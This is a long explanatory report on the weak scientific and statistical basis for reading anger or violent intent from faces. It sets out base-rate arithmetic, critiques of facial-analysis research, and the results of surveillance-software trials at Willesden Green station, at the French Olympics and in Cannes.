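Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial movement must meet to be treated as the expression of an emotion. The table shows how they apply to scowling and anger.

| Condition | What it requires | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak evidence when faces move spontaneously |
| Specificity | People who are not angry rarely scowl | Most studies do not report it |
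| Generalisability | Both hold across situations and cultures | Little support outside industrialised societies |
| Validity | Independent evidence shows that the person is angry | Researchers almost never test it |

Reliability here means sensitivity. By the cut-offs the review adopts, 70% to 90% is strong evidence, 40% to 69% is moderate and 20% to 39% is weak. The largest analysis it cites pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, with figures for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%.

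In an announcement from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), Barrett said that about 25% of angry people scowl. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts the figure at about 35% in urban cultures, but this includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. By these figures, software that relied on scowls would miss 65% to 75% of angry people, who might instead cry, smile or widen their eyes.

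How often people scowl when they are *not* angry matters even more. The review has no overall figure because most of the studies left it out, but it does have examples. People scowl when they concentrate or feel confused. In a 1983 experiment, babies scowled when an adult took a biscuit away. The researchers called it anger, but members of the same team later decided the movements were a sign of general distress. Another group recorded fetuses knitting their brows at 20 weeks.

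The missing figure, how often people who are not angry scowl, makes a large difference. Suppose 5% of the people in a station are angry and a quarter of them scowl. If 5% of the others also scowl, then among 100,000 people, 1,250 angry people and 4,750 others are scowling, so about 21% of the scowling people are angry. If 10% of the others scowl, the share drops to 12%. This share, the positive predictive value, is easy to confuse with sensitivity, the probability that an angry person is scowling. A diagram in the review itself labels sensitivity as positive predictive value.

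Validity is the hardest condition to meet because nobody has an independent test for anger. Barrett and colleagues report that the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same when people get angry. Researchers therefore usually ask people how they feel or assume that a situation made them angry. Some of the people counted as angry may not have been, which could partly explain the low figures for scowling. In that case, faces would be more informative than they appear, but developers would not have trustworthy labels.

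Posed expressions match the predictions much more closely. When researchers ask people to show how they look when angry, most produce something close to the predicted scowl. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could copy photographs of all the standard expressions, but when they acted out scenarios, only happiness and surprise clearly matched the predictions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity for fear, happiness and surprise, but not for anger.

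Culture can change what counts as a threatening face. Most Western researchers treat wide eyes and a gasping mouth as the expression of fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read the same face as anger or an intention to attack. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, called a scowling face angry 65% of the time. They often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces, so the 65% is weak evidence that they share the Western view. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* concludes that people learn from their culture how to find emotional meaning in a face.

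Annotators' standards can also shift while they work. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children sorted faces into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw many scowling faces became less likely to call a given face upset, and those who saw many calm ones became more likely to. An annotator who has spent a week on footage of brawls may therefore label a mild scowl differently from one who has been watching footage of a library.

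### The case for informative faces

Many psychologists think Barrett and colleagues go too far. The sharpest dispute is over how to interpret the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols updated the analysis that supplied the 22% figure in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), and concluded that there is no meaningful association between emotions and the predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), disputes this, calculating that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

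Both sides can be right, because an effect that counts as large in psychology may be too small for judging individuals. In the earlier analysis, the average correlation between emotion and the predicted facial expression was 0.31. If both followed bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with the stronger expression would have the stronger emotion about 60% of the time. The correlation is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but a guard who used expressions to choose between two strangers would do only slightly better than chance.

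*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to study which expressions appear in which situations outside the laboratory, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each kind of expression was associated with particular situations, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. Keltner told Anwar, who reported the result for the University of California, that it supports Darwin's theory that facial expression of emotion is universal.

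This is the best evidence that people in different countries use their faces in similar ways. But the study linked faces to situations and collected no reports of people's feelings, so it doesn't show that software can read 70% of emotions correctly. Knowing that an expression is common at weddings doesn't reveal what a particular guest feels. The study also suggests that software could judge an expression better if it had information about the situation, which a close-up of a face leaves out.

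Some defenders of the theory have revised it. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in the voice, gaze, head, body and touch. Vendors who combine several of these signals can claim some support from the revised theory, but it gives less reason to trust a camera that records only faces.

The defenders can also cite *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis*, which compared how strongly players felt after each point with how strongly they showed it. After lost points, negative feelings and negative expressions correlated at 0.64, about twice the average in the pooled studies. However, this correlation describes changes within the same player from one point to the next. A nurse who has known a patient for weeks can make that comparison, but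 a station camera films most people for a few seconds and has no record of how they usually look.

Ekman attributes the gap between faces and feelings to "display rules", social norms about which emotions to show. A clerk who is furious with his boss may smile at her. Barrett and colleagues think instead that smiling can be a real part of anger when it helps someone get past an obstacle. On either theory, a camera may record an angry person smiling.

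### If software could read anger perfectly

Imagine that a company solves all these problems and builds a camera that is never wrong about anger. Its alerts would have a likelihood ratio of

share of attackers who are angry / share of harmless people who are angry

In the earlier example, 10 of a million passers-by are about to attack someone. Suppose all 10 are angry, along with 5% of everyone else. A camera that detects anger perfectly would flag the 10 attackers and about 50,000 people who are angry about something else, such as a cancelled train or a parking fine. About one alert in 5,000 would be for an attacker. The likelihood ratio is 20, and better anger detection cannot raise it. For at least half the alerts to be correct, no more than about one harmless person in 100,000 could be angry.

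Real software would do worse. Under the figures assumed above, software that relied on scowls would flag two or three of the attackers and about 60,000 other people, so roughly one alert in 24,000 would be for an attacker. If half the attackers were calm, even the perfect camera would have a likelihood ratio of only 10.

Anger is a more useful sign of violent intent where harmless people are rarely angry. A furious face might justify a closer look in a quiet library. Fights are more likely in a casualty department or outside a football ground, but harmless anger is also more common there.

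### Faces said to come before an assault

One way around this limit would be to find an expression that people make before an assault but not when they are merely angry. Matsumoto and Ekman tried to find one in a patent application, *Systems and Methods for Analyzing Facial Expressions, Identifying Intent and Transforming Images* (2011). They describe a procedure in which recent assault victims recreate their attacker's expression. The victims then compare the picture with alternatives to remove irrelevant expressions, and people with experience of similar attackers confirm the result.

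The application describes a strong, reddened face for attackers who lose control and a much fainter one for those who planned the attack. The table compares the planned-assault face with four ordinary expressions, using other researchers' definitions, which vary slightly.

| Proposed face | Brows lowered (4) | Upper lids raised (5) | Lids tightened (7) | Lips tightened (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
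| Planned assault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Anger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confusion | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All three movements that the planned-assault face requires also occur in this version of the fearful face. A fully frightened person would also raise the inner and outer brows and stretch the lips, but people often show only part of an expression, so a system that looked for the planned-assault face could easily flag a frightened victim as an attacker. The movements in the planned-assault face are also harder for a camera to detect because they fall in the lowest three of five intensity levels.

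Matsumoto and Hwang, his colleague at the training company Humintell, then tested whether other people recognise such faces. In one experiment, *Differences between individuals with and without experience with assault* (2013), students looked at 12 expressions, including one for planned assaults and one for loss of control. Humintell's *Facial Signs of Imminent Aggression* (2015) summarises four studies in which three groups of police officers from two cultures and two groups of students picked out the same faces. The company concludes that the research identified "exactly which faces are associated with an impending attack", and sells a tool that teaches people to spot them.

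The agreement shows only that people share an idea of what an attacker looks like, which they could have got from films. The victims did see real attackers, but they recreated the faces from memory and knew that an attack had followed. Nobody counted how many people made the same face during an argument and then walked away, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The patent application is more cautious than the advertising. It says that there is "no certainty" that any expression will precede a dangerous act, and that its purpose is to make people more attentive. But it also suggests that someone who sees the face might take pre-emptive action, which would require much stronger evidence.

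Recordings of real confrontations give less support to reading faces. In American Police Beat, police trainer Derrick Crews summarises a study of 174 recorded arrests that checked whether nine behaviours came before a suspect resisted. Four behaviours, which did not include glaring, did so more often than chance would explain: moving into the officer's personal space, taking a fighting stance, clenching the fists and putting hands in pockets. Resisting arrest is not the same as assault, and glaring is a crude measure of facial expression, but the study at least compared behaviour with what people went on to do.

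Crews nonetheless lists a tightened jaw among the "accurate predictors" of violence. That cue comes from studies of which faces and gestures people *believe* are dangerous, and the arrest study did not include it among its nine cues. Crews also describes research showing that fear can make people clench their jaws and fists, pace and look around. People who expect the police to treat them unfairly because of their social group may feel this fear more often. A system that treated these signs as aggression could produce more false alarms for groups that have reason to be nervous around police.

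### Micro-expressions

Vendors usually cite micro-expressions as the reason a camera could detect anger that an attacker is hiding. These are brief movements that supposedly appear when a person suppresses a feeling. The idea has some basis in anatomy. Dawel and colleagues explain that one nerve system moves the face in response to real emotion and another moves it on purpose. After certain brain injuries, patients can smile on request but not at something pleasant, and other injuries have the opposite effect. In healthy people the two systems work together, so an expression produced by emotion alone is rare.

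The most relevant claim is in Matsumoto and Hwang's *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (2018). They acknowledge that the few earlier studies of micro-expressions and lying were inconclusive, and suggest that those studies may have used too narrow a range of durations to define a micro-expression. That may be right, but a researcher who can widen the definition has more chances to find a difference between liars and truth-tellers. The new definition therefore needs a test on new people, preferably by researchers who don't work for a company that sells training in reading faces.

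Even a reliable sign of concealed emotion would be a poor sign of violence, because people routinely conceal their emotions. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, an adult gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present containing something like a broken pair of sunglasses. The children smiled and said thank you, but their lowered eyes and slumped shoulders showed their disappointment. Emotivae treats such a mismatch as a sign of intent, so its standard would count these children as showing intent.

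### A danger score built on one headbutt

The "danger score" that Bargagni built from a clip of a man headbutting a journalist shows how these ideas might become an alarm. The score combines the level and rise of anger and arousal, a turn towards unpleasant feeling, emotions such as worry, and the absence of pleasant ones. It compares each signal with its values over the previous three seconds. An alert requires, roughly, that three things happen together:

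1. Anger is rising.
2. Arousal is high or rising.
3. The person's mood is unpleasant, or he shows few pleasant emotions.

The combined score must also stay at 0.7 or above for at least 0.3 seconds. It first reached 0.7 at 27.12 seconds, and the blow came at 29 seconds. If the alert came only after the full 0.3 seconds, the journalist would have had about 1.6 seconds of warning instead of the advertised 1.9.

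Bargagni chose the rule's components, the three-second window and the cut-offs after watching the man attack. With that many adjustable parts, it is not hard to find a rule that triggers shortly before a known moment. Bargagni also describes the man's anger as "reinforced by disgust", but notes that the extract contained no measurements of disgust. Worry was close to its maximum throughout the period Bargagni discusses, so it can't have indicated that something was about to change.

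The larger problem is what the clip leaves out. Counting it as a test gives this table:

| | Violence followed | No violence followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1 | 0 |
| No alert | 0 | 0 |

With no harmless cases, the false-positive rate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An alarm that sounded whenever somebody held out a microphone, or one that sounded constantly, would produce the same table. One success is also weak evidence of sensitivity. A rule that caught only one attack in twenty would have a 5% chance of catching the only attack in the test, even if its inventor had fixed the rule beforehand.

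To estimate the rate of false alarms, Bargagni would have to freeze the rule and run it on interviews in which people became angry but hit nobody. The rule of three also works for time. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/T. Three hours of heated but peaceful interviews without an alert would therefore show that the rate was probably below one an hour, and 72 hours would show that it was probably below one a day.

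Bargagni calls the pattern "a reliable early-warning signature" and imagines smart glasses that alert their wearer. The clip does show signs of rising anger before the headbutt. But the same signs could appear whenever a reporter asks an unwelcome question, and most people who dislike a question don't attack the reporter.

### Wide faces and aggressive men

Other researchers look for signs of aggression in the shape of the face, which does not change with emotion. They usually measure the width-to-height ratio, which is the width across the cheekbones divided by the height of the upper face. *In your face* (Carré and McCormick, 2008) found that this ratio predicted 15% of the variation in men's aggression during a laboratory task but did not predict women's aggression. The study also included university and professional ice hockey players.

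Explaining 15% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. If that were accurate, the wider-faced of two men would be the more aggressive about 63% of the time. Later work mostly found a weaker link. Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong (2015), in *Men's Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Aggression*, pooled the existing studies and found a small but statistically significant link in men. Geniole, Denson, Carré, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence from Meta-Analyses of the Facial Width-to-Height Ratio*, carried out a similar review and described the earlier evidence as mixed. Their review included only two unpublished studies. If researchers who found no link tended not to publish, a pooled result based on the published studies would be too high.

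The largest samples give the least support for judging aggression from faces. In *Self-reported aggressiveness does not follow facial masculinization in diverse South Asian populations*, Kleisner, Štěrbová and colleagues (2026) cite a re-examination of the facial width-to-height ratio in 137,163 people, which found no substantial link with aggression or other behavioural traits. Their own study tested the related belief that people with masculine-looking faces are aggressive. They photographed 742 women and 736 men from 16 populations, 15 of them in South Asia, and marked 72 points on each face from the front and 21 from the side. They scored each face by its position on a line from the average woman's face to the average man's.

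After adjusting for age and body mass, Kleisner and colleagues found no consistent association between this score and participants' answers to an aggression questionnaire. Assistants read the questions aloud to participants who could not read, and people may admit less aggression to an interviewer than on paper. The study also measured overall masculinity instead of the width-to-height ratio. Still, a strong and universal link between face shape and temperament should have shown up somewhere among the 16 populations.

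Even a strong link between facial structure and violence would not help a guard foresee when a man will attack, because his cheekbones, like his habitual walk, are the same every day.

### Telling two sets of photographs apart

The neural network mentioned earlier, which classified Chinese men as criminals or non-criminals, also relied on still photographs. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 on 1,856 identity pictures. The 1,126 pictures of non-criminals came from the internet. The other 730 came from the police, and some showed wanted suspects who had not necessarily been convicted. Most of the crimes were not violent, so the classifier would reveal little about violent intent even if it worked.

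Because the two groups of pictures came from different sources, the network could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. Critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly. One feature that separated the groups was the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, which was about 20% smaller in the criminals. Smiling widens that angle by pulling the corners of the mouth apart. The network may therefore have sorted the men by expression, since men look more cheerful in pictures chosen for websites than in pictures from police files.

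Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face, which removed the collars, and had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles, but not for subtler differences between a relaxed face and a tense one. They conceded that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and expected the classifier to do worse if they could.

In their original paper, they had also defended their result by assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random. The classifiers could no longer separate the groups, so they had not simply memorised the pictures. But random labels also mix police and internet pictures in both groups, so a classifier that had learned only where each photograph came from would also be unable to separate them.

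## Camera systems in use and the cost of their false alarms

A fixed camera avoids that shortcut, since it films everyone in the same place and with the same picture quality. But buckets, puddles and people waiting for friends also set off alerts, which somebody has to deal with. Public trials in London and France recorded the results of using this kind of software on real crowds, but neither ended up testing whether it can predict an assault.

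### A year of alerts at Willesden Green

TfL considered 77 possible uses for its trial at Willesden Green Underground station and chose 11, from counting passengers to detecting someone on the track. The software analysed images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old. Alerts appeared on an iPad fixed next to the supervisor's monitor. The table gives the alert totals for some of the things the software was meant to detect, including any alerts that staff triggered in simulations.

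| What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 |
| People in closed areas | About 7,000 |
| Possible danger to a passenger, such as standing over the yellow line | Over 4,500 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| People stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Weapons | 6 |

The system generated over 44,000 alerts. About 25,000, mainly for fare evasion, were only for later analysis. It sent the other 19,000 to supervisors, about 55 a day.

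An early list of uses in TfL's data protection assessment included spotting violence against staff from "movement, audio and behaviour", but the cameras had no microphones. TfL used raised arms as a trigger in place of aggression, and these produced only about 0.15% of the alerts. The six weapon alerts probably all came from the police officer who posed with a machete and a handgun, since nobody reported a real weapon during the trial.

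### Correct alerts that staff switched off

Staff marked only 1% of the alerts as invalid, according to TfL. This figure does not measure how many alerts were useful, because an alert was valid if the software had found what it was programmed to find, whether or not anyone needed to know. Supervisors had a separate button for "valid, no action required".

TfL calls the litter alert "very accurate" because it did find newspapers and paper cups, but it found so many that it frustrated the staff, and TfL turned it off. TfL also turned off an alert for people passing a gate at the end of one platform, because it correctly detected the driver every time a train terminated there. Night supervisors asked TfL to switch off every alert except the one for people on the track when the station was closed, since they already knew who was in the building.

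The alert for bikes and e-scooters gave false alerts because the software couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, or an unfolded folding bike from any other bike. TfL says it shut this alert down after "high numbers of false alerts". Its 644 alerts were more than 3% of those sent to supervisors, so if even a third were wrong, they alone should have pushed the share of invalid alerts above 1%. Staff probably didn't mark every mistake they saw.

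Many alerts got no response. TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary, and 25 supervisors and managers tried it. Staff acknowledged over 60% of all alerts, but only 36% of those about passengers in possible danger. TfL had based some of these on behaviour seen before suicide attempts. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, so TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically after an hour. Responses declined towards the end of the trial.

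Some supervisors nonetheless used the system on every shift and valued it. It alerted them to passengers who had fallen and to people in areas closed to the public, and they responded to more than 300 alerts with an announcement asking passengers to stand back from the platform edge. These benefits came from alerts about where people were and whether they were upright, which a supervisor can check at a glance.

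### The French law left out fights

France ran a much larger experiment around the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 let police and transport companies apply software to live pictures from security cameras at sports and cultural events, and a decree listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a forbidden area
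- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The list did not include fights, and the law also banned facial recognition and other biometric methods. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence of how well cameras detect violence, let alone predict it. According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of an evaluation committee created by the law, some staff at the Paris metro operator RATP asked for the detection of brawls, and some at the national railway SNCF asked for the detection of violent acts.

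The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes. The first three used software from the French company Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. The table shows results for three kinds of event during the Olympics. An alert counts as relevant if the operator thought it mattered for security.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | Wrong | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
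| Person in a forbidden area | RATP | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Overcrowding | RATP | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |

The software did best at geometric tasks, such as detecting whether someone is inside a marked area or counting the people in it, but it still made mistakes. In a flat image, a person standing on a platform can appear to be on the track, and at one site moving tree branches set off intruder alerts.

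Abandoned objects are harder because the software has to work out whether a bag belongs to anyone nearby. It can flag a suitcase as abandoned when the owner has only stepped out of the frame for a minute. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for objects, 81 were for things like cleaning equipment that had been left unattended but didn't need investigating. The Comité d'évaluation calls these operational false positives, as distinct from technical ones, where the software detects something that isn't there. TfL's litter alerts were also operational false positives.

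The results for fires and falls were very poor. The software mistook illuminated shop signs and fountains at sunrise for fires. In early tests, the Paris police found that it confused people on the ground with any object of about the same size, and they decided not to use that function during the Games. In Cannes it mistook a pavement for a fallen person. These errors matter for predicting violence because a person lying down is far easier to recognise than a person about to hit someone.

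Nobody knows how many events the software missed. To find out, staff would have had to watch the same footage and note every event the software should have flagged, or stage events and check whether it flagged them. The Comité d'évaluation asked for such tests, but the operators carried out few of them. The percentages in the table are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates.

### Too little evidence to keep it or drop it

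Very few alerts led anyone to act on the ground. The Paris police sent officers once, to an intruder at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, and SNCF intervened seven times. One reason is that the Games were an unusual place to test the software. An average of 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region each day, so officers were usually already near whatever the cameras detected. The software was useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had a large area without permanent patrols.

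In *Rapport d'information*, the French senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer experiment with better evaluation. This is a fair verdict on the programme as a whole, since most deployments lasted a day or two and staff had little time to adjust the software. But it is rather generous to fire and fall detection, for which the limited evidence was almost all bad.

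Parliament extended the experiment twice. The law for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps moved its end from March 2025 to 2027, and a public-order law known as RIPOST then moved it to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST in August 2026. Police can now also use the software around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Permits last up to three months and can be renewed while the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology, fears that this will make use of the software nearly permanent, and notes that it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will continue.

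### Why the people who use it like it

All four French users wanted to keep the system. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so almost nobody sees most of the footage live. Software that picks out one camera in a thousand can be useful even if it is often wrong.

Staff accounts are mostly favourable. One SNCF operator told the Comité d'évaluation that the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. In an internal survey, five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the tests to continue. RATP halved the time it took to respond after an alert. SNCF had particular reason to tolerate mistakes about luggage, since abandoned objects force it to set up a security cordon about 14,000 times a year.

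These reports deserve some weight, because the people who made them had to deal with the false alarms. But the SNCF staff had all volunteered, and six people are a small sample. They were also judging software for detecting intruders and suitcases. An operator can see at once why the software mistook a bucket for a bag, and the mistake harms no one. If the software flags a man as about to become violent and he then boards his train, the operator learns nothing about what triggered the alarm.

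Police officers in Paris were less enthusiastic. One said the technology was perhaps the future but not the present.

### An alert every thirty seconds

At the Cannes Film Festival in May 2024, the software raised alerts faster than people could check them. The city ran it on 17 cameras for 13 days, with one municipal police officer on duty at a time. It raised 37,194 alerts, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night.

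Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, none of which required anyone to go and look. They never got to the other 11,555. Officers told the Comité d'évaluation that they found the large number of alerts discouraging.

Cannes did better later in the year, after it chose its cameras more carefully, worked more closely with the supplier and raised the threshold for an alert. The officers became much more positive about the software. But nobody had measured how much it missed at the lower threshold, so the city couldn't tell how much more it missed at the higher one.

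### Looking for a gun

Guns should be much easier to detect than intentions, because a gun has a characteristic shape and people who check the picture can usually agree on whether one is there. Wintics still chose not to offer gun detection in France because it thought its software wasn't good enough.

Cannes tried the Videtics version. During the festival it raised many false alarms over outstretched arms, and one over a person scratching their nose, while missing some police officers' guns, especially those held close to the body. By the Christmas market it was detecting the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it also flagged children's toy pistols and still confused weapons with pushchairs and bag straps. The only alert that sent Cannes officers to the scene during the experiment was for a sword at the funfair, a blunt katana that somebody had won as a prize.

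The soldier's rifle was real but harmless, and the katana was reasonable to check. Software that detects a weapon can't determine whether someone intends to use it, so even with perfect gun detection, an officer would still have to judge intent.

In American schools, a false alarm from similar software can bring armed police. In October 2025, a gun-detection system made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him before they found the bag.

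The school's principal told families that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The staff had correctly seen no gun, but the principal did not realise they had cancelled the alert and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert acknowledged the mistake and said that the process had "functioned as intended", since its purpose was to get a picture in front of people quickly. That defence covers the software's part, but an alert about a gun leaves very little time for a correction to reach people before they act.

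### The person who checks the alert

Vendors often answer worries about false alarms by saying that a person makes the final decision, which the French law also required. How much protection this gives depends on how well people check alerts that are nearly always wrong.

Hospitals have the most experience with false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, about 89% were false. Nurses who hear so many false alarms can develop alarm fatigue, becoming slower to respond to all alarms.

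Laboratory work suggests that people respond less often to less reliable alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Those whose alarms were true 25% of the time ignored most of them, including true ones.

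That pattern cannot be assumed to hold exactly for a camera whose alerts are right once in a thousand times, because guards have instructions and supervisors, and glancing at a screen takes less effort than abandoning a task. But it suggests that guards who receive more false alerts will give less attention to true ones. The low response to TfL's safeguarding alerts would fit this, although shift changes and voluntary use may explain it equally well.

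A reviewer who conscientiously looks at every picture may also miss real threats because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see, but people had got used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

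The share of images containing a target that an alert reviewer sees is the software's positive predictive value. During the Olympics, RATP's three kinds of alert totaled 2,085, of which 14 were relevant, or about 1 in 149. Targets were therefore rarer than in the hardest version of the experiment. Suppose a reviewer missed 30% of the true alerts in the station example, where the software flagged 9 of 10 attackers. The software and reviewer together would catch only about 6 of the 10, reducing sensitivity from 90% to 63%.

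Fleck and Mitroff's follow-up, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many of these misses came from people pressing "no" too quickly, and that they largely disappeared when people could take back an answer. An undo button on an alert screen might therefore help, but it would help less with warnings of violence, because a fight may have started by the time a guard reconsiders.

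People can also trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

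The first of these mistakes is easy to overlook in a security room. If an operator used to patrol the screens at random and now waits for alerts, the camera system has to catch more events than it misses and also make up for those the operator would have seen unaided. The French trial couldn't measure this because it didn't count missed events.

The same alert can be ignored because of alarm fatigue or trusted too readily because of automation bias. An officer in Cannes who gets 119 alerts an hour will come to expect the next one to be false. A head teacher who gets one alert about a gun in a year has no such experience and may well act at once. A system that false alarms have made almost useless to its regular operators can therefore still be dangerous when its alerts go to someone who isn't used to them.

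Interface design also affects how operators check alerts. Neither French product marked on the screen what had triggered an alert, so operators had to search the picture for the reason. RATP would have liked a marker, whereas SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without the software's influence. A marker saves time, but an operator who sees a red box around a man's hands is already inclined to think something is wrong with them.

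### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms fall on people who have ordinary reasons for doing what the software is meant to detect. In both trials, these were often people at work, such as train drivers at Willesden Green and maintenance crews on French railway tracks. At the Cannes festival, everyone the software detected in forbidden areas was a security guard.

The systems also flagged homeless people. The French software sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still as abandoned objects, and the Comité d'évaluation mentions homeless people in particular. At Willesden Green, the alert for a person on the floor picked up rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. TfL presents this as a chance to offer them care, and it may have been, but a less sympathetic operator could use the same alert to make them leave.

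Many of the fare-evasion alerts came from parents with children at the start and end of the school day, because the software looked for two people going through a gate together. TfL fixed this by having the software ignore anyone shorter than the gate. It could do so because the error had an obvious cause and the children could be identified by height. A system that wrongly flagged people whose hands shake or who pace when they are anxious would have no similar way to exclude them, since shaking and pacing are the cues it is meant to use.

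Neither trial provides much evidence on whether false alarms fall more heavily on some ethnic groups. TfL processed no data on ethnicity, and it blurred people's faces except, later in the trial, in images of suspected fare evasion. This gave passengers some privacy but prevented anyone from comparing error rates between groups. Software that counts bodies inside a line may have little scope for racial bias, except in failing to detect some people.

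Some software that reads emotion has shown racial bias. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Both programs are now old, and newer ones may do better. But if a security camera had the same bias, its false alerts for "anger" would disproportionately flag Black passengers, and a guard checking them would see a face the system had already labeled angry.

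The harm to a person wrongly flagged depends mostly on what happens next. At Willesden Green, usually nothing happened, because a supervisor dismissed the blurred picture or never looked at it. Most of those passengers will never know they were flagged, and TfL stated in its own assessment that they had no control over the use of their data. Questioning by an officer takes a few minutes, which is tolerable once but less so for a man stopped every week because of how he moves. Police pointed guns at the boy at Kenwood High School after a false alarm over a bag of crisps.

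## How such systems are tested and what the law requires

The London and French trials ended without a count of the events the software had missed. Researchers who predict violence from written records, such as criminal histories and psychiatric notes, have done more testing, and their results show how a model can look accurate and still be unreliable. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of 40 models, covering about 2.4 million people in total. It included only "black box" methods such as neural networks, whose workings are hard for people to follow. Most of the models predicted violence over months or years, and none analysed surveillance video.

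### Forty models, three outside tests

Kozhevnikova and colleagues report AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99 in their summary, though their full table also includes a 0.63 and a 0.65. They judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias and only three to be at low risk. A high-risk rating means that the published figures may be too high, but it doesn't prove that a model is bad, because one serious fault is enough for that rating under the checklist they used.

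The most common faults were in the statistics. A model needs enough violent cases for the number of variables it considers, which researchers express as

events per variable = violent cases / candidate variables

Under the checklist, models built with complex methods should have more than 20 events per variable. Only 6 of the 40 models did, and 20 had fewer than 10. A Canadian model of violence among hospital inpatients had 26 violent outcomes and 67 variables, or 0.4 events per variable, yet its AUC was 0.91. Even if none of the 67 variables were related to violence, about three would appear to be by chance at the usual 0.05 significance level. A model that relies on such coincidences fits the cases used to build it well but does worse on new ones, a problem called overfitting.

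All the studies tried to test their models on data held back from training. This test works only if the held-back cases play no part in building the model. For eight models, the researchers first chose variables based on how each one related to violence. If they used the whole dataset for that step, the held-back cases influenced the choice, and the test was easier than it looked.

In six studies, the predictor variables may have overlapped with the definition of the outcome. If a nurse's note about threatening behaviour is used both as a warning sign and as evidence that violence occurred, the model is partly predicting its own input.

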